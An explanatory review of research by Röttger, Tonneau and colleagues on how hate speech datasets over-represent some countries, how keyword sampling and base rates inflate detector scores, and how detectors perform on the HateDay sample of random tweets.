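# Paul Röttger and colleagues on how well hate speech datasets represent the world's countries and cultures

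## What is a hate speech dataset, and why does it matter where its posts come from?

A hate speech dataset is a collection of online posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. Researchers use these datasets to train detectors, which are computer models that score or label new posts, and to measure how well they work. Platforms rely on detectors because of the volume of posts. Paul Röttger's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (2023), opens with figures from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In the second quarter of 2022, only 0.02% of content views on Facebook showed hate speech, yet Meta took down more than 13.5 million pieces of it that quarter.

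Definitions of hate speech vary. Röttger and colleagues define it as a post that attacks, threatens or promotes violence against a person or group because of a perceived group characteristic, such as religion, gender or nationality. They use a separate label, "offensive", for posts that are full of insults or swearing but don't attack anyone for belonging to a group.

In his thesis, Röttger challenges several assumptions behind the field's good main results, including that hate speech in English equals all hate speech. He proposed adding languages then, and tested how few labelled posts a detector needs to learn a new one. He later took up a more specific question, about countries that share a language, with Scott Hale and others in a group led by Manuel Tonneau of Oxford, the World Bank and New York University. Tonneau is first author of the joint papers, which include a 2024 survey of the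 countries that existing datasets represent and HateDay, a test of detectors on one ordinary day of tweets. Röttger is now a Departmental Lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he focuses on the safety and social impact of large language models, according to the University of Oxford's page *Dr Paul Röttger*.

### How a dataset is made

Anyone building a hate speech dataset first has to choose posts. Choosing them at random is expensive, because annotators would read hundreds of harmless posts for every hateful one, so most builders search for words they expect hateful posts to contain. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 73 used keyword search, more than any other method. They also found that 26 drew on pages or forums that tend to attract hate, and 25 on posts by particular users (many datasets combine methods). Seventy of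 the datasets included posts from Twitter, now X.

Collecting posts by keyword can greatly increase the share of hate in a dataset. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *NaijaHate*, a study Röttger was not involved in, by labelling both a keyword sample and a random sample of Nigerian tweets. They drew the keyword sample of 1,607 tweets using 89 hate-related words from lexicons and online dictionaries and 45 words for groups that Nigerians often target. In that sample, 33% of tweets were hateful, compared with about 0.16% of 30,000 random tweets. Hate was therefore roughly 200 times more common in the keyword sample than on Nigerian Twitter as a whole.

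The hateful tweets in the two samples also differed in wording. As expected, only 7.5% of those in the keyword sample contained none of the search words, but in the random sample the figure was 93.8%. The second figure is based on only about 48 hateful tweets, but the gap is so wide that the small number hardly matters. Most hate on Nigerian Twitter did not use the words on a list that researchers had compiled for Nigeria. A list compiled for the United States would presumably miss even more of it.

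Once the posts are chosen, annotators label them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of doing this, and the later papers use the distinction. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply fixed guidelines whatever they think of them, which is what a platform needs to enforce a policy. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, which suits a researcher who needs to know what people find hateful. Röttger and colleagues argue that the worst case is a dataset whose makers never chose between the two, because its labels reflect neither a consistent rule nor an interpretable spread of opinion.

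They illustrated the difference with a small experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 tweets. Annotators who gave their personal views agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average, while those given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group got only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time, so the definition alone did not improve agreement. High agreement is limited evidence of quality, however, because annotators who all follow the same guidelines will agree about a post even where those guidelines suit one country's usage but not another's.

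The last step is to train a detector on most of the labelled posts and test it on the rest. In recent years the detector has usually been a language model that was already trained on general text and is then trained further on the labels. The test is weak because its posts came from the same keyword search as the training posts, so a detector can do well by learning the search words. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, put abuse at probably less than 1% of real content and called nearly all of the 63 training datasets they reviewed "radically unrepresentative".

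### The same word in two countries

Where a post comes from matters partly because countries that share a language can use the same word differently. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation for Pakistani in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom, and the Spanish verb "fregar" can carry a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. A detector that is given only the text must score the same post identically in Karachi and in Bradford. The surrounding words sometimes make the meaning clear, but in a five-word post they often don't.

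A detector trained mostly on British posts may flag harmless Pakistani posts, in effect enforcing British norms on Pakistan. It may also miss hate whose targets or slurs weren't in its training posts. The Fulani, for instance, are a major target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain. For these reasons, the group works with "geo-cultural contexts", each of which pairs a language with a country, such as English in Nigeria. Tonneau and colleagues admit that this is a rough stand-in for culture, and it fails most clearly for diaspora communities.

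An earlier study, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), measured how often people in different countries disagree about whether a post is hateful. The researchers built a dataset called CREHate by having people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts. They took 980 posts from an existing collection that leans heavily towards North America. They found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each of the four countries outside the United States, using keywords supplied by local people. In total, 1,061 people labelled posts. Five from each country labelled each post, and the majority label became that country's label.

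The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% of the posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

The 56.2% figure needs a comparison, because panels of only five people would disagree about some posts even if they came from the same town. Lee and colleagues took the 25 labels on each post, drew two random panels of five without regard to country, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random panels agreed on about 81% of posts, and the average pair of countries agreed only about two percentage points less often. That difference is too large to be a fluke, but most of the disagreement in CREHate is ordinary disagreement between individuals. Country matters much more for some pairs than for others. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often than the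 random panels, while Australia and Britain agreed more often.

Even the Singapore figure may partly reflect the kind of person who signs up to each recruitment service, rather than nationality. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through Tictag in Singapore, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States and Prolific in the other three countries, and they list this among their limitations. However, agreement was lower on posts collected for particular countries (76.2%) than on those from the American-leaning collection (80.5%), as one would expect if local knowledge matters. Two of the researchers reviewed 400 of the disputed posts and found that the most common apparent reasons for disagreement were sarcasm and annotators' bias on divisive topics.

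CREHate thus supports a moderate version of the claim that geography matters. People in different English-speaking countries label the same posts differently, modestly on average but considerably for some pairs of countries and some posts.

### Why a good score can hide a poor detector

The share of posts that are hateful, known as the base rate, has a large effect on how useful a detector is, and it's easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of all other posts. Give it 100,000 posts from a dataset in which 30% are hateful, then 100,000 from a platform where 0.7% are. (The 0.7% is the average that Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, found on Twitter.)

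| | Dataset (30% hateful) | Platform (0.7% hateful) |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 30,000 | 700 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 24,000 | 560 |
| Other posts flagged | 3,500 | 4,965 |
| Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 87% | 10% |

Recall, the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, is 80% in both columns. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful (bottom row), falls from 87% to 10% even though the detector is the same. The platform has so many harmless posts that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more false alarms than the 560 correct hits. To reach 87% precision on the platform, the detector would have to lower its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.08%.

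A base rate of 30% is not unusual for a published dataset. When Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, trained a detector on three widely used datasets, the hateful share was 41.5% in the Spanish set, 41.8% in the Italian and 31.5% in the Portuguese. The example also optimistically assumes that the detector still catches 80% of hate on the platform, even though much of that hate won't contain the keywords it learned from.

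Most detectors give each post a score instead of a yes or no, so precision and recall depend on the cut-off. Average precision summarises all cut-offs in one number. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by going down the list of posts from highest score to lowest. If a list of ten posts has two hateful ones, in first and fourth place, precision is 1 at the first hateful post and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, or 100%.

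A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, which is about 30% on the dataset above and 0.7% on the platform, so scores are hard to compare across samples. A score of 10% on the platform would be about fourteen times better than chance, but moderators would still see many posts that aren't hateful. In Tonneau and colleagues' Nigerian study, average precision was between 83% and 90% on the kinds of skewed samples that researchers traditionally use, and 34% on the random one. The lower base rate explains part of a drop like that, and differences in the hateful posts themselves may explain some of the rest.

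### Two other ways to test

One response to the trouble with datasets is to write the test posts by hand, as in *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of 3,728 short English test cases by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues. The team interviewed 21 people at British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate about what detectors get wrong. They based 29 tests on the answers and on known problems from earlier research. Eighteen cover distinct ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs or deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

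Most of the glaring errors were on harmless posts. Perspective, Google's commercial scoring service, caught every direct threat in the test suite but correctly passed only 15.6% of the posts that quote hate to condemn it. Average scores on ordinary datasets would not have shown where the errors were.

Multilingual HateCheck extends the suite to ten more languages, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. They also chose target groups to suit each language, so only the Hindi tests include lower-caste people. But the suite covers only one variety of each language, such as Argentinian Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Egyptian Arabic. It can show that a detector is weaker in Arabic than in Italian, but not whether a detector that works well on Argentinian Spanish also works well on the Spanish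 used in Spain.

Handwritten cases are also limited because about 70% of them are hateful in both suites. They show what a detector can't do, but they don't show how often the problem comes up or how many false alarms a moderator would face. Measuring those requires a random sample of real posts, drawn from a complete record.

In *Just Another Day on Twitter*, Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023) presented Twitter Day, a dataset of all the roughly 375 million tweets posted worldwide in 24 hours from 21 September 2022. According to a 2023 blog post of the same title from the German social science institute GESIS, some 80 scholars collected the tweets ten minutes after they were posted. The blog post suggested that this might be one of the last collections of its size because Twitter was restricting access to its data.

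## Which countries do hate speech datasets represent?

Tonneau and colleagues first used Twitter Day to assess existing datasets in *From Languages to Geographies*, which they presented at a workshop on online abuse in June 2024. They collected the datasets and worked out which countries the people who posted the labelled tweets came from. They then compared this mix of countries with that of Twitter's users and of everyone who speaks the language.

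### How much of the data is in English

Röttger and colleagues searched for datasets in eight languages that are common on social media. The Hate Speech Data Catalogue, a public list, gave them 80 candidates. A 2021 survey by Poletto and colleagues added 20, and the first three pages of Google results for each language added 43.

Röttger and colleagues kept a dataset if it came with a paper or README file describing its construction, was public or available from its creators on request, and focused on hate speech. They used a broad United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers pejorative or discriminatory language about people based on who they are. Seventy-five of the 143 candidates met all three criteria. The most common reason for rejection was that a dataset covered toxic or offensive language in general.

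| Language | Candidates | Datasets kept | Labelled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 29 | 623,272 |
| Arabic | 16 | 12 | 478,326 |
| Spanish | 9 | 7 | 48,861 |
| German | 10 | 7 | 120,085 |
| Turkish | 7 | 6 | 151,921 |
| French | 8 | 6 | 25,486 |
| Portuguese | 11 | 5 | 46,914 |
| Indonesian | 7 | 3 | 14,904 |

English makes up 39% of the datasets and 41% of the posts. Arabic has almost as many posts, but 403,688 of them come from a single dataset.

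According to Tonneau and colleagues, the English share fell steadily from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. The drop is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share is cumulative and the 100% consists of two datasets. A tally of the survey's list by year of publication is more informative, and it also shows a decline, at least in this collection. If a multilingual dataset counts once for each language, English accounts for 10 of the 15 datasets from 2016 to 2018 (67%), 13 of the 34 from 2019 to 2021 (38%), and 6 of the 26 from 2022 to early 2024 (23%). Five of the non-English entries in the last period come from Multilingual HateCheck, but without them the English share is still only 29%.

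Wang and colleagues disagree. They found that the English share of their 135 datasets in 36 languages stayed stable in every year with more than three datasets. They suggest that differences in search scope and method might explain the conflict, which is plausible. In the 2024 survey, English accounted for 52 of the 80 candidates from the catalogue, but only 7 of the 43 from Google searches run separately for each language. Wang and colleagues started from the same catalogue and added papers from Google Scholar searches with English keywords, which may have missed work in other languages. They also counted datasets of abusive and offensive language. The English share is probably falling among the eight languages of the 2024 survey, but it's unclear whether it is falling across the whole field.

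### How to find the country behind a tweet

Counting datasets by language doesn't show whether an English dataset comes from Lagos or Los Angeles. To compare countries, Tonneau and colleagues looked at English, Arabic and Spanish datasets. People speak each of these languages in many countries, and Twitter is the main source of data for all three.

Public datasets usually leave out users' locations for privacy, but some include tweet IDs, which can be used to look up the tweets. The team gathered these IDs, asking the datasets' creators for them where necessary, and requested from Twitter any coordinates attached to each tweet (a geotag) and the location the user had typed into their profile. If a tweet had a geotag, they assigned the geotag's country to the user. Otherwise, they ran the profile text through Google's geocoding service, which matches place names to countries. They dropped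 tweets that had neither.

Only 1–2% of tweets have geotags, so most of the results depend on the locations people type into their profiles, which can be out of date or useless ("Planet Earth"). For each language, one member of the team checked 50 locations that Google had matched and 50 that it had not. Google had matched 92–96% of the first group correctly. In the second group, 12–16% contained a usable location that Google had failed to recognise, such as a flag emoji or "Down Under". These samples are small, but geocoding was clearly a smaller problem than the earlier steps, where the team lost far more tweets, especially in English.

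| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter datasets with tweet IDs | 9 of 15 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 6 |
| Tweets with IDs | 155,974 | 456,892 | 24,752 |
| Tweets with any location information | 64,057 | 251,178 | 14,684 |
| Tweets matched to a country | 50,116 | 247,408 | 13,273 |
| Matched tweets as a share of all labelled posts | 8% | 52% | 27% |

The team then compared the authors' countries with three reference populations. They used Twitter Day for the Twitter users who write in each language, Facebook's advertising tool as a proxy for social media users in general, and published statistics for all speakers. The advertising tool estimates how many people in a country use Facebook and Instagram in a given language. The published statistics cover only native speakers for Arabic and Spanish. These figures are rough. For example, the advertising tool gives 1.66 billion users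 of English, more than the 1.5 billion people who speak it according to the published statistics.

The survey's main measure is a ratio: how many times more, or less, a country appears among dataset authors than among speakers. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Invented country | Share of speakers | Share of Twitter users | Share of dataset authors | Representation relative to speakers |
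|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 60% | 72% | 3 times over |
| B | 6% | 20% | 18% | 3 times over |
| C | 30% | 12% | 6% | 5 times under |
| D | 40% | 8% | 4% | 10 times under |

Country A has 24% of the speakers but 72% of the dataset authors, so its ratio is 3. Country B has the same ratio with a quarter as many authors, so a high ratio doesn't mean a country has plenty of data.

### Which countries dominate, and why

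The United States and the United Kingdom dominate the English datasets, Jordan the Arabic ones, and Chile and Spain the Spanish ones. All these countries have a much larger share of dataset authors than of speakers or Facebook and Instagram users. Australia and Canada are also over-represented in English. Pakistan, India and Nigeria are among the countries under-represented in English. The same goes for Iraq, Algeria and Egypt in the Arabic datasets, and for Peru, Venezuela and Colombia in the Spanish ones.

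Tonneau and colleagues see a general trend for richer countries to be over-represented. The English results fit this trend well, but the Arabic results fit it less well, since Jordan is more over-represented than Saudi Arabia or Kuwait despite being much poorer.

Jordan leads because of one dataset, for which Ahmad and colleagues (2023) collected 403,688 tweets by filtering for users in Jordan's main cities and had native speakers of Jordanian Arabic label them. Chile's position is also largely due to one dataset, which Arango Monnar and colleagues (2022) collected by searching for Chilean keywords. Both teams said they had chosen their country deliberately. The skew in the Arabic and Spanish data therefore comes largely from a few careful national projects, and one large new Egyptian dataset could completely change the distribution for Arabic.

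To see how far Twitter itself explains the skew, the team correlated each country's share of dataset authors with its share of Twitter users. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, with both shares rising together. The result was 0.99 for English, but only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic. The mix of countries in the English datasets is thus close to that of English-language Twitter, which is itself unrepresentative of English speakers.

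But Tonneau and colleagues also argue that sampling choices skew the English datasets, because they see large gaps between the datasets and Twitter. Such gaps can exist despite a correlation of 0.99, because one very large country is enough to push the correlation close to 1. In the invented table, the correlation between the Twitter and dataset columns is 0.999, even though countries C and D have only half the share in the datasets that they have on Twitter. The table also shows how the two causes can combine. Country D's share shrinks by a factor of five between speakers and Twitter users, then halves between Twitter and the datasets.

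The evidence for the first cause is stronger. Even a random sample of English tweets would contain few from Nigeria relative to its number of English speakers. The gaps between the datasets and Twitter could come from researchers' keywords or from timing, since the nine English datasets date from 2016 to 2022 and Twitter Day covers one day in September 2022. Almost none of the English papers mention a country focus, so they offer little evidence for checking this.

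### How much the missing posts matter

The English result is based on 8% of the labelled posts. The team could not use about three quarters of the posts because they came from other platforms, were written for the dataset, or had no tweet ID available to the team. These posts include an 80,000-tweet dataset by Founta and colleagues (2018), one of the largest in English. Many of the remaining tweets were no longer on Twitter or had no location information.

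A random 8% sample would be large enough, but Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that this one is probably not random, since people in some countries may be more willing to state where they live. The high correlation with Twitter Day does not rule out this bias. If Americans fill in the location field more often than Nigerians, both the datasets and Twitter Day will look more American than they are, and the two will still correlate. The exact ratios are therefore not very reliable. The dominance of the United States and the United Kingdom is a safer finding, because differences in how often people state their location would have to be very large to produce it.

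The team also studied only Twitter, and 14 of the 29 English datasets contain no tweets. They expect similar results for Reddit, whose users are also concentrated in a few countries, but they couldn't test this.

Country is also a rough stand-in for culture, both because of diasporas and because it hides differences within a country. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Aboki" in *AfriHate*, a collection of datasets in 15 African languages. The word means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Matching each language to one country also works badly for posts that mix languages, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes mixed-language hate speech datasets as still scarce.

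### Who labels the posts

A dataset can contain Nigerian posts and still reflect another country's norms if people elsewhere label them. Tonneau and colleagues therefore looked for the origin of both the posts and the annotators in every English, Arabic and Spanish dataset of real posts. Four of the six Spanish datasets (66%) and seven of the eleven Arabic ones (63%) gave both origins, and the two matched at least partly.

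None of the 25 English datasets reported both where its posts came from and where its annotators came from. For the posts, most named only a platform, such as Twitter. For the annotators, they often named only a crowdsourcing service, whose workers may live anywhere. Founta and colleagues did report that 48% of their annotators were from Venezuela. That doesn't prove the labels are wrong, since Lee and colleagues found with CREHate that labels from different countries differ only modestly on average, though more for some pairs of countries. But without both origins, people using an English dataset can't tell which pair of countries they are dealing with.

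Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast. Some Arabic dialects, such as Moroccan and Syrian, are not mutually intelligible, so researchers have to assign each post to annotators who understand its dialect. Researchers who work on English, many of them in the United States, may treat English data as American data.

### The recommendations and later datasets

The survey ends with three recommendations. Dataset builders should choose a country as well as a language, by using local keywords or selecting users by location. They should hire annotators from the same place as the posts and report the annotators' demographics. To share data while protecting users, they should publish an anonymised version and provide the full one on request.

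The first recommendation has drawbacks. Local keywords improve the geographic fit, but they still miss most hate, as the Nigerian study showed. Selecting users by location avoids this problem but leaves out everyone who doesn't state their location.

Tonneau and colleagues followed the third recommendation themselves by merging the public English datasets into the *English Hate Speech Superset*, which had 338,072 posts in its April 2024 version. They replaced usernames and links with placeholders and ask users to explain what they want the data for. Merging doesn't correct the skew. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained partly on this collection. It credits the collection with "extensive geographic coverage", nearly the opposite of what the survey found, although the same passage mentions the collection's documented cultural biases.

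Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets came with no annotator demographics, and only 18 included information on annotators' location, such as nationality. Most of these datasets predate the recommendations, so the figures don't show whether the advice has worked.

Several newer projects do what the survey recommends, some of them with members of the same group. Röttger is a co-author of AfriHate, for which Muhammad and colleagues trained native speakers as annotators because the usual crowdsourcing platforms had no annotators for the African languages it covers. They collected keywords from native speakers and from the followers of local social media influencers. Some of the datasets still contain few hateful tweets, with only 147 in isiZulu compared with 3,974 in Swahili. AfriHate is also organised by language, and people speak Swahili in at least seven countries, so its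 Swahili dataset again raises the question of which countries it represents.

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) starts from countries instead. It samples 3,200 YouTube comments per country from channels associated with India, Kenya and Nigeria. The full collection had about 1.6 billion comments for India and only about 80 million for Nigeria, so a random sample of it would have been almost entirely Indian. Half of each country's sample is nearly all keyword matches, and the other half is nearly all random. Three local annotators labelled whether and how each comment refers to gender, which is a broader question than whether it is hateful.

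Local annotators did not always agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on the final labels was 0.77 in India and 0.72 in Kenya, but only 0.47 in Nigeria. Nigerian annotators often split over short phrases such as "man must hustle". Three annotators are a small panel for a country as varied as Nigeria, where people can read the same phrase differently.

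Other teams have covered regions within a country or reported more about their annotators. *BIDWESH* (2025) covers three regional dialects of Bangla, with 3,061 sentences in each. Dialect experts translated the sentences and then labelled them, so the dataset does not contain posts that people in those regions wrote. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of handwritten tests for Southeast Asian languages, lists where its translators and annotators are from, such as Bangkok for Thai. It also reports that their average age was about 20 and that all of them had enough English to enter an English-medium university, so although they are local, they are hardly typical of their countries.

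None of these projects repeats the 2024 location analysis. Repeating it would now be difficult because Twitter has ended the free academic access that Muhammad and colleagues relied on for AfriHate. Koch and colleagues wrote in 2026 that datasets remain concentrated in a few languages and in the Global North, but they cited the 2024 survey for this, so their statement isn't independent confirmation.

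Tonneau and colleagues infer from their results that detectors are more likely to make mistakes in under-represented countries, but they didn't test any detectors. The inference is reasonable, though the effect could be anywhere from trivial to severe. It might be small because most recent detectors are built on language models already trained on a lot of general text, possibly including Nigerian or Pakistani English, and because some hate speech is much the same everywhere.

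## How well do detectors work on an ordinary day of tweets?

Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors directly in HateDay, which they presented in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Tonneau and two of his co-authors had already found in NaijaHate, a study of Nigerian Twitter, that average precision dropped steeply on random tweets. HateDay extends that comparison to eight languages and four countries.

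### How the group built HateDay

The group removed retweets from Twitter Day and drew 20,000 random tweets in each of Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 each from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, using the locations in users' profiles. That makes 240,000 tweets in twelve sets.

The eight languages cover about 54% of the original tweets posted that day. HateDay leaves out languages with no dataset in the Hate Speech Data Catalogue, most notably Japanese, which accounts for 21% of tweets. Detectors for these languages are presumably worse, if they exist at all.

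Three people labelled every tweet in a set as hateful, offensive or neutral, following the same fixed guidelines, and the majority label counted. Before starting, they practised on batches of 100 posts from older datasets until their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.7.

The annotators for India, Kenya and Nigeria were citizens of those countries. Matching annotators to countries was harder for the language sets. The Arabic annotators came from Egypt, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates, but all three Spanish annotators came from Mexico, so they may have missed usages particular to Spain or Chile.

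### What the day contained

On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India, and was 0.4% in English and 1.0% in German. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

The kind of hate also varied. In the German set, 66% of it was political, such as "Greens are vermin". In India, 41% was religious, and most of that attacked Muslims. The Arabic set contained no political hate and the Kenyan set no religious hate, but the Kenyan result is weak evidence because the set has only 31 hateful tweets. If 9% of Kenyan hate were religious, a sample of 31 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

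Tonneau and colleagues report that 1.7% of the 20,000 tweets in the Indian set are hateful, which would be 340 tweets, but they also give a count of 430, which would be 2.15%. One of these figures must be wrong. They say that the hateful share is below 2% in every set, so 340 fits the rest of the paper better.

### What the detectors scored

For each language and country, the group tested up to five detectors from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, choosing from the most downloaded as of August 2024. They found none made for Kenya. They also tested the "Identity Attack" score of Google's Perspective and two general language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Both language models had 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and they are far behind today's best.

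Average precision across models was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of handwritten test cases. The 9.4% average includes weak detectors. The best detectors for each set average about 20% on HateDay, and the same detectors average about 47% on academic datasets.

| Set | Best detector on HateDay | Academic datasets (%) | HateDay (%, with 95% confidence interval) |
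|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective | 40.1 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| German | Model trained on GAHD | 64.3 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 30.9 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5 | 11.1 ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | Perspective | 18.7 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| English | Perspective | 52.9 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| Turkish | Perspective | 31.4 | 6.5 ± 3.8 |
| India | Perspective | 61.9 | 42.9 ± 5.8 |
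| Nigeria | NaijaHate model | 65.7 | 30.9 ± 1.3 |
| United States | Perspective | 52.9 | 12.3 ± 3.4 |
| Kenya | Perspective | 31.6 | 9.1 ± 6.1 |

(GAHD is a German dataset that Röttger co-authored. For Perspective on the English academic datasets, the paper gives 52.9% in one place and 58.9% in another.)

These scores are too low for a platform to remove posts automatically. No cut-off gave the best detector both precision and recall above 50% in any of the twelve sets. The gap between scores on academic datasets and on real tweets varies widely. In French, Perspective scored almost the same on both, but in Indonesian its score was more than four fifths lower on real tweets.

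The detector that did best on the academic datasets was also not always the best on HateDay. In Spanish, a detector called RoBERTuito scored 72.6% on the academic datasets and Perspective scored 50.9%, but on HateDay RoBERTuito scored 8.2% and Perspective 34.1%. Tonneau and colleagues attribute Perspective's lead on HateDay to Google having optimised it for unfamiliar data.

Another likely reason for the drop is that some detectors were trained on part of the academic data. The NaijaHate model, for instance, was trained on one of the four datasets that make up the Nigerian academic test. This overlap is another reason to distrust high academic scores, and it means the drop doesn't purely measure the difference between curated and random posts.

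Tonneau and colleagues also conclude that detectors trained for the task beat prompted language models, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models. The researchers asked each model three times whether a post was "hateful" or "non-hateful", without defining either term, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the post's score. That allows only four possible scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets well.

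### Do detectors do worse outside Europe?

The best detectors averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in the three non-European ones. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that performance is especially low for non-European languages, but French and Spanish account for most of the gap. English (10.1%) scored no better than Arabic (10.2%) or Indonesian (11.1%), even though it has by far the most datasets. Turkish, which Perspective doesn't officially support, scored lowest.

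"European language" is also a poor guide to where people live, since many Spanish and Portuguese tweets come from Latin America. If the country results show any pattern, it is the opposite one. Detectors worked much better on tweets from India and Nigeria than on those from the United States, though they did worst on tweets from Kenya.

On the Nigerian tweets, the NaijaHate model scored 30.9% and Perspective only 8.6%. The gap is weaker evidence for local data than it looks, because Tonneau and colleagues note that their guidelines drew partly on the definition and instructions behind the NaijaHate model, which would favour it. The model's confidence interval of ±1.3 points is also hard to believe, because only about 60 of the Nigerian tweets (0.3%) are hateful and Perspective's interval on the same tweets is ±6.5 points.

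### How much of this is arithmetic?

The three headline numbers can't be compared directly, because average precision depends on the base rate. Random guessing would score about 70% on HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay, so 87.2% on HateCheck is only moderately better than chance, while 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times better. Part of the fall would happen even if the detectors were equally good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in both datasets.

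Hateful posts really are rare on platforms, and a moderator who opens a queue of flagged posts cares how many of them are hateful, even if the detector would look better on a dataset with more hate. I think this is a good reason to use real base rates when judging whether detectors are usable, but it doesn't justify using them to compare countries.

 Those need an adjustment for the base rate.

If a detector's recall and false alarm rate stay the same, the odds that a flagged post is hateful are proportional to the odds that any post is. Suppose that, at one cut-off, 42.9% of the posts a detector flags in India are hateful, compared with 1.7% of all posts there. The figure would then be about 18% in the United States, where 0.5% of posts are hateful, and about 8% in Kenya, where 0.2% are. Perspective's actual scores were 12.3% in the United States and 9.1% in Kenya. The calculation is rough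 because average precision combines many cut-offs, but it suggests that much of India's lead comes from its higher share of hateful posts. India's higher score doesn't show that Perspective is better at recognizing hate in Indian tweets than in Kenyan ones.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because nearly all tweets are neutral. If three people each labeled a random 95% of tweets neutral, they would all agree on about 86% of them. The group published a more informative measure, which corrects for chance, with a larger version of the dataset.

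### The larger release and GPT-5.1

In November 2025, Tonneau and colleagues expanded HateDay to 540,000 tweets. Each of the twelve sets now has 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 sampled in proportion to the likes, replies, retweets and quotes they received in their first ten minutes. The second sample better reflects what people see, as opposed to what they post.

The new version has two definitions of hate, one that still includes political hate and one that follows Twitter's policy at the time, which excluded it. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used the policy definition in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* and found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the eight languages, less than half the earlier 0.7%.

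The change of definition can't explain the whole fall, at least in India. Religious hate alone made up about 0.7% of Indian tweets in the first version (41% of 1.7%), but all non-political hate makes up only 0.56% in the new one. Tonneau's review of the labels probably explains much of the difference. He checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected the labels he thought were wrong. This should make the labels more consistent, but it also gives one person the final say on slang in eight languages.

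Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, averaged about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.42 for the worldwide English set and between 0.51 and 0.64 for the four country sets. People may judge tweets from a single country more consistently, although the tweets themselves also differ between sets. Disagreement over the labels limits how well any detector can score.

The table shows the best scores on the new random tweets under Twitter's definition. The last column uses the same rough adjustment as above to estimate each score if every set had the English base rate of 0.19%. This adjustment tends to overcorrect, so the true values probably lie between the last two columns.

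| Set | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision (%) | Adjusted to the English base rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31 | 13 |
| Turkish | 151 | 2 | 1 |
| Spanish | 97 | 28 | 19 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8 | 6 |
| German | 74 | 12 | 10 |
| English | 58 | 11 | 11 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8 | 12 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21 | 33 |
| India | 167 | 28 | 12 |
| Kenya | 59 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 52 | 7 | 8 |
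| Nigeria | 51 | 5 | 6 |

After the adjustment, Indonesian is level with French, English and German, and India is close to Kenya. Detectors clearly fail on Turkish, which has the lowest score of the eight languages despite having the second-highest base rate. Arabic also looks weaker than most, but by a smaller margin. Portuguese looks best, but its position could easily change because it has only 32 hateful tweets. The results don't divide well into European and non-European languages.

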